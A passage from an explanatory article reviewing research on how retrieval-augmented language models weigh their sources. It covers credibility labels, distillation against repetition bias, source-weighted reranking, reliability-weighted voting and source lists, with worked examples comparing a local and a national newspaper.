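Khan and colleagues see no conflict between these results, because the first instruction was to ignore a preference the model already had, while the others gave it a direction to follow. The shopping test also differs because prices and delivery times appear in the listings, and most Amazon sellers have no reputation for the model to set aside. It therefore shows that a prompt can change which details count, which is easier than overcoming trust in a famous newspaper. Even so, the two instructions multiplied the odds by only 2.5 and 1.9, well short of the factor of six in the invented example.

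Song and colleagues report more success with a prompt that counters preconceptions about sources. They propose that a model relies on the source when a listing leaves something out. If a hotel's entry doesn't mention parking, for instance, the model may guess from what it associates with the booking site. Supplying the missing information also reduced the preference, which supports this explanation and gives operators a remedy that doesn't require prompting the model about bias.

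General warnings about bad sources have not worked well. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) gave models one document from an obviously unsuitable source, such as a fan-fiction site, along with 15 irrelevant documents. They asked for an invented fact from the first document, such as a fictional agency's budget. Their prompt included instructions to ignore any source that wasn't clearly trustworthy and to abstain if not confident. Every model still repeated the invented fact in more than 35 per cent of cases, and most did so nearly every time.

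The same models could identify the better sources when asked. They did much better when the prompt included a reliable document that gave a different figure, so part of the difficulty seems to be leaving a question unanswered when the text contains an answer. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did best on all the tasks. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

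Asking a model to assess the documents first doesn't necessarily help either. In *ConflictScore* (2026), gpt-oss-20b judged how trustworthy the retrieved documents were before rewriting its answers to TruthfulQA questions, and its score rose from 85.03 to 85.19.

Schuster and colleagues used a more specific prompt to counter repetition bias. It told models to identify which sources supported each option, assess their credibility and not let simple repetition influence the choice. The prompt only partly reduced the bias, but it worked better against two copies from one account than against two accounts that agreed, as it should.

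### Labelling documents by credibility

Instead of asking the model to judge its sources, an operator can make the judgement and put it in the prompt. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, attached a label of high, medium or low credibility to each document. They combined relevance, age and source reliability in one rule, with each quantity on a scale from 1 (low) to 3 (high):

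credibility = min [ max(relevance − ⌊age / threshold⌋, 1), source reliability ]

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. If the threshold is two weeks, a highly relevant article from a reliable newspaper drops two levels after five weeks, to "low". Because the rule takes the minimum, a good rating for source, relevance or recency can't make up for a bad rating for either of the others.

One of their tests used 480 multiple-choice questions from news quizzes. Three-quarters of the articles in the prompt were fakes that language models had written to support a wrong option. The table shows the share of correct answers:

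| Model | No labels | Labels | Labels, with a request to reason about them | Trained to use labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 23.1% | 40.8% | 45.0% | not tested |
| Mistral 7B | 20.4% | 31.5% | 39.4% | 61.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.4% | 22.7% | 27.3% | 48.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 17.9% | 21.3% | not tested | 44.2% |

With four options, random guessing would give 25 per cent. Labels alone helped ChatGPT considerably but left both Llama models below that level.

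For the last column, Pan and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 questions with labelled documents and the correct answers, and had it write explanations that took the labels into account. They then fine-tuned the smaller models on these explanations. The labels in the training data reflected only how relevant a document was to the question, but the trained models also made good use of labels based on source and age. They seem to have learned to follow labels regardless of what the labels are based on. This is the study's most useful result for a community with its own ranking of sources, because the community could change the labels without retraining the model.

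The training effect is smaller than the table suggests. As a control, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on similar data without labels or explanations. This control scored 32.9 per cent without labels and 38.3 per cent when given them. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore accounts for 15 points of the rise from 17.9 to 44.2 per cent. When both models had labels, the control scored about 6 points lower.

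The quality of the labels mattered more. On three other sets of questions, the trained Llama 2 7B scored an average of 14.4 points higher with perfect labels than with labels from a retriever. This gain is an upper limit, because the perfect labels marked the passages that supported the answer. A finer scale from 0 to 9 lowered the scores of untrained models in 12 of 16 cases, so even a community with precise opinions about its sources may get better results by sorting them into three groups. All these models are now old, and current ones may need less help to use a label.

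### Training the preference itself

A developer can also change the model so that it responds differently to sources without any label from the operator. Schuster and colleagues did this for repetition bias with distillation, in which one model, the student, learns to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Their teacher was the original Gemma 3 4B, and the student was the same model with a small set of additional trainable weights. Each training example had two versions: U, with one table on each side, and R, in which one table appeared twice. The student learned by minimising

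loss = 0.2 × KL[teacher(U) ‖ student(U)] + 0.8 × KL[teacher(U) ‖ student(R)]

KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the student's answer probabilities are from the teacher's, and is zero when they are the same. The first term keeps the student close to the original model when nothing is repeated. The second trains it to give the same answer when a table appears twice.

Suppose the teacher gives a civil registry's entry a probability of 0.70 and a social media user's entry 0.30 (invented figures). The student starts out identical to the teacher, so the first term is zero. But when the user's table appears twice, the student's probability for the registry falls to 0.40. The second divergence is 0.70 × log(0.70/0.40) + 0.30 × log(0.30/0.60) = 0.18, and the loss is 0.15. If training brings the student to 0.68 without repetition and 0.65 with it, the loss drops to 0.005. The student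 has moved slightly away from the original preference, but repetition now has little effect on its probabilities.

The researchers trained on 1,500 conflicts involving newspapers and private individuals and tested on government agencies and social media accounts. They combined the trained model with a prompt that told it to consider credibility, so the results show the effect of both together (in percentage points, averaged over seven training runs):

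| Comparison | Effect of repetition, before | Effect of repetition, after | Preference for government, before | Preference for government, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government and no source | 45.9 | 9.6 | 29.6 | 21.5 |
| Government and social media | 33.2 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 9.1 |

The paper's headline figures of a 79.2 per cent reduction in repetition bias with 72.5 per cent of the original preference retained come from the first row. In the second row, the preference for government sources nearly tripled instead of staying the same. The method was therefore much more precise at reducing the influence of repetition than at preserving the original preferences. Schuster and colleagues tested it on only one small model, and don't know whether it would work with ordinary prose or other tasks.

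The teacher in this method supplies the existing ranking of sources. A developer could install a new ranking by replacing the teacher's probabilities with chosen ones, such as 0.40 for the national paper and 0.60 for the local one. Schuster and colleagues didn't try this, so their results don't show how well a model would learn a ranking that contradicts its own, or whether it would extend that ranking to newspapers outside the training data.

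Song and colleagues provide more direct evidence that training can create or weaken a preference for particular sources. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses, one marked as better. When one source supplied the better item more often, the models learned to prefer that source. For example, if a booking site has the better hotel in 80 per cent of the pairs, a model can be right 80 per cent of the time by looking only at the site's name. If each site has the better hotel in half the pairs, the name no longer helps and the model has to use the hotels' details. Balancing the training data in this way reduced models' existing preferences.

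Balancing moves a model towards having no preference between sources, which may not be what a community wants. By the same logic, making the local paper correct in more than half the pairs should produce a preference for it. That preference could persist on subjects where the local paper is wrong more often, because the model has learned to favour the paper without learning when it is reliable.

### Weighting sources before the model reads them

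A search service's operator can leave the model alone and change what reaches it. The simplest method multiplies a document's similarity to the query by a weight for its source:

score = similarity × source weight

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested hand-set source weights on 120 health documents and 10 queries. The weights ranged from 0.95 for peer-reviewed research and 0.90 for government to 0.40 for users' posts and 0.30 for AI-generated text. The share of the top five documents on the right topic rose from 48 to 72 per cent. But the weights contain no information about topics, so this gain probably reflects which kinds of source happened to cover the topics in this small collection.

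The method had less effect on the problem it was meant to solve. The collection included ten documents with false medical claims, all from low-weighted types of source. Their share of the top five results fell only from 32 to 28 per cent, and it rose for two queries. An AI-generated document needs more than three times the similarity of a peer-reviewed one to outrank it, so the false documents probably stayed in the top five because too few of the 15 candidates for each query came from better sources. Retrieving more candidates before applying the weights might therefore help more than penalising low-weighted sources more heavily.

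*Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) adds the two quantities instead:

score = α × trust + (1 − α) × similarity

Whether trust and similarity are added or multiplied can change which document ranks first. Suppose an encyclopedia article that barely touches on the question has a trust score of 0.95 and a similarity of 0.20, while a forum post that addresses it directly has 0.30 and 0.80. With α at 0.5, adding gives the article 0.575 and the post 0.55, while multiplying gives 0.19 and 0.24. The article ranks first under adding because its high trust makes up for its low similarity. The same system also shows the trust scores to the answering model and tells it to rely more on documents with higher scores.

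### Giving each source a vote

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, go further and search each source separately. The model writes one answer per source, and a weighted vote decides between them. A website therefore gets one vote however many pages it publishes, which protects against the kind of repetition that misled the models in Schuster and colleagues' study. This method also removes the limit set by the retriever in the newspaper example, because the system can consult the local paper on every question. But a publisher with several websites could still get several votes unless the operator treats them as one source.

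Hwang and colleagues estimate the weights from agreement between sources:

1. Every source starts with the same weight and answers a set of test questions.
2. The weighted vote chooses an answer to each question.
3. A source's reliability w is the share of its answers that match the chosen ones, leaving out questions on which it has no information.
4. Its new weight is N × w − 1, where N is the number of sources. The process then repeats until the weights settle.

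In one of their examples, six sources receive a question about when a television series returned. Three give no answer. Two, with estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, give November 2018, and one, with an estimated reliability of 0.89, gives November 2017. A simple vote picks 2018. The formula gives the two wrong sources weights of 0.56 and 0.92, which total 1.48, and the right one a weight of 4.34, so the weighted vote picks 2017.

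Querying every source soon takes a lot of computation, so the system queries them from most to least reliable and stops once four have returned something relevant. With 1,000 simulated sources, this cut the amount of text processed by 99.1 per cent and lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy only from 78.0 to 76.8 per cent.

The estimates were also fairly close for three real sources. For two politicians fact-checked by the site PolitiFact, the estimated reliabilities were 0.175 and 0.539, against true shares of 0.165 and 0.606. PolitiFact picks claims that need checking, so these figures don't describe everything the politicians say. For an X account that posts breaking news, the estimate was 0.660 and the true share was 0.738. Hwang and colleagues warn that the method is hard to apply to specialised topics, where there are few other sources for comparison, and that it would react too slowly if someone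 hacked a reliable account.

Weights based on agreement replace the model's built-in ranking with the majority view of whatever is in the collection, which is not really a community's choice. *CrEst* (2025), which scores each retrieved document by how similar it is to the others, can give high scores to unreliable documents when they make up more than half of the results. A town's only local paper could also receive a lower weight for reporting things no other outlet covers. The voting system would work equally well with weights people had chosen, and the town's residents could then decide how to treat such a paper.

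### Lists and user controls

The strictest form of weighting gives some sources a weight of zero. An operator can restrict a search to a list of allowed sites, or block the sites on another list. Excluding fan-fiction sites would have solved the problem that most models failed on in Ahdritz and Kleiman's test, since a model can't repeat a claim it never receives. However, a list can't supply sources that block the service's crawler, and it can leave the model with too little to read.

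In the voting experiments by Hwang and colleagues, accuracy was 68.9 per cent when they always consulted the four most reliable of 1,000 sources, and 76.8 per cent when they chose the four most reliable that had something relevant. Each simulated source had a 60 per cent chance of covering a given question, so four fixed sources would supply 2.4 answers on average and none about 3 per cent of the time (0.4⁴). A short list needs a fallback for questions it doesn't cover.

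Pan and colleagues argue against discarding documents with low credibility, because imperfect labels can remove useful ones. Their results are mixed. On questions about recent events, discarding raised ChatGPT's score from 57.9 to 76.9 per cent, while labels raised it to 67.3 per cent. On the questions with fake news, discarding raised the score only from 23.1 to 29.1 per cent, while labels raised it to 40.8 per cent. The filter probably removed many genuine articles along with the fakes, since removing only the fakes should have raised the score much more. The comparison with their trained models is inconclusive, because they didn't report how those models scored after discarding.

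Someone also has to decide how much weight each source gets. Wikipedia's editors keep a public table of their collective judgements on the reliability of frequently discussed sources, which could supply the weights for any of these methods, but the experiments described here didn't test it or any other community-made list. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon chose their own weights, Hwang and colleagues calculated theirs, and Pan and colleagues knew which articles were fake because they had made them.

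Khan and colleagues call for controls that let users adjust or override a model's source preferences, and for more transparency and auditing tools from developers. Pan and colleagues give examples using credibility labels. A service could raise the credibility of documents that match a user's profile or search history, or an organisation could rank its private records above public databases. But matching a user's interests doesn't make a document accurate. A label would affect the model the same way whether it meant "reliable" or "what this user tends to like", so the service should tell users which it means.

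False labels can defeat any method that relies on labels. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon found that their system was worse at suppressing misleading documents when they carried the labels of better sources. Hiding the source from the answering model avoids part of this problem. It also weakens the built-in preference, as Song and colleagues showed by masking web addresses and site names. An operator could apply the chosen weights during retrieval, using verified addresses, and then remove the names before the model reads the documents. However, the model could then no longer use the source to judge claims in the documents it receives.

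### Is it wise to override trust in institutions?

The argument for keeping the built-in preference is that it's often right and most people don't have time to check claims themselves. A method that can rank a careful local paper above a national one can also rank a propaganda site above both, and none of the methods above includes a way to distinguish the two uses.

But the built-in ranking isn't neutral either. Nobody chose it openly, and users can't inspect it. Song and colleagues found that it often leads models to pass over items that meet a request better. It also works against individuals who know more than an institution does. A published list at least lets people see the weights and argue about them.

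How often each source is right should matter more than either general argument. In the example of the two newspapers, the national paper might be right about national politics 90 per cent of the time and the local one 80 per cent, with independent errors. (These figures are also invented.) When they disagree and one of them is right, it would be the national paper 69 per cent of the time. Cutting the national paper's share of the answers from 80 to 40 per cent would then lower accuracy on these disagreements from 62 to 46 per cent.

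Suppose the local paper is right about council business 95 per cent of the time and the national paper 80 per cent. The local paper is now correct in 83 per cent of such disagreements, and the same change raises accuracy from 30 to 57 per cent. Always following the local paper on council business and the national paper on national politics would raise accuracy further, to 83 per cent on council business and 69 per cent on national politics.

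A fixed share for each paper is therefore a poor rule for accuracy, although it could make sense if the residents mainly want the local paper to be read. They would get more accurate results by setting weights by subject and checking them against a record of which paper turned out to be right. That record would also show where they were wrong to trust the local paper.
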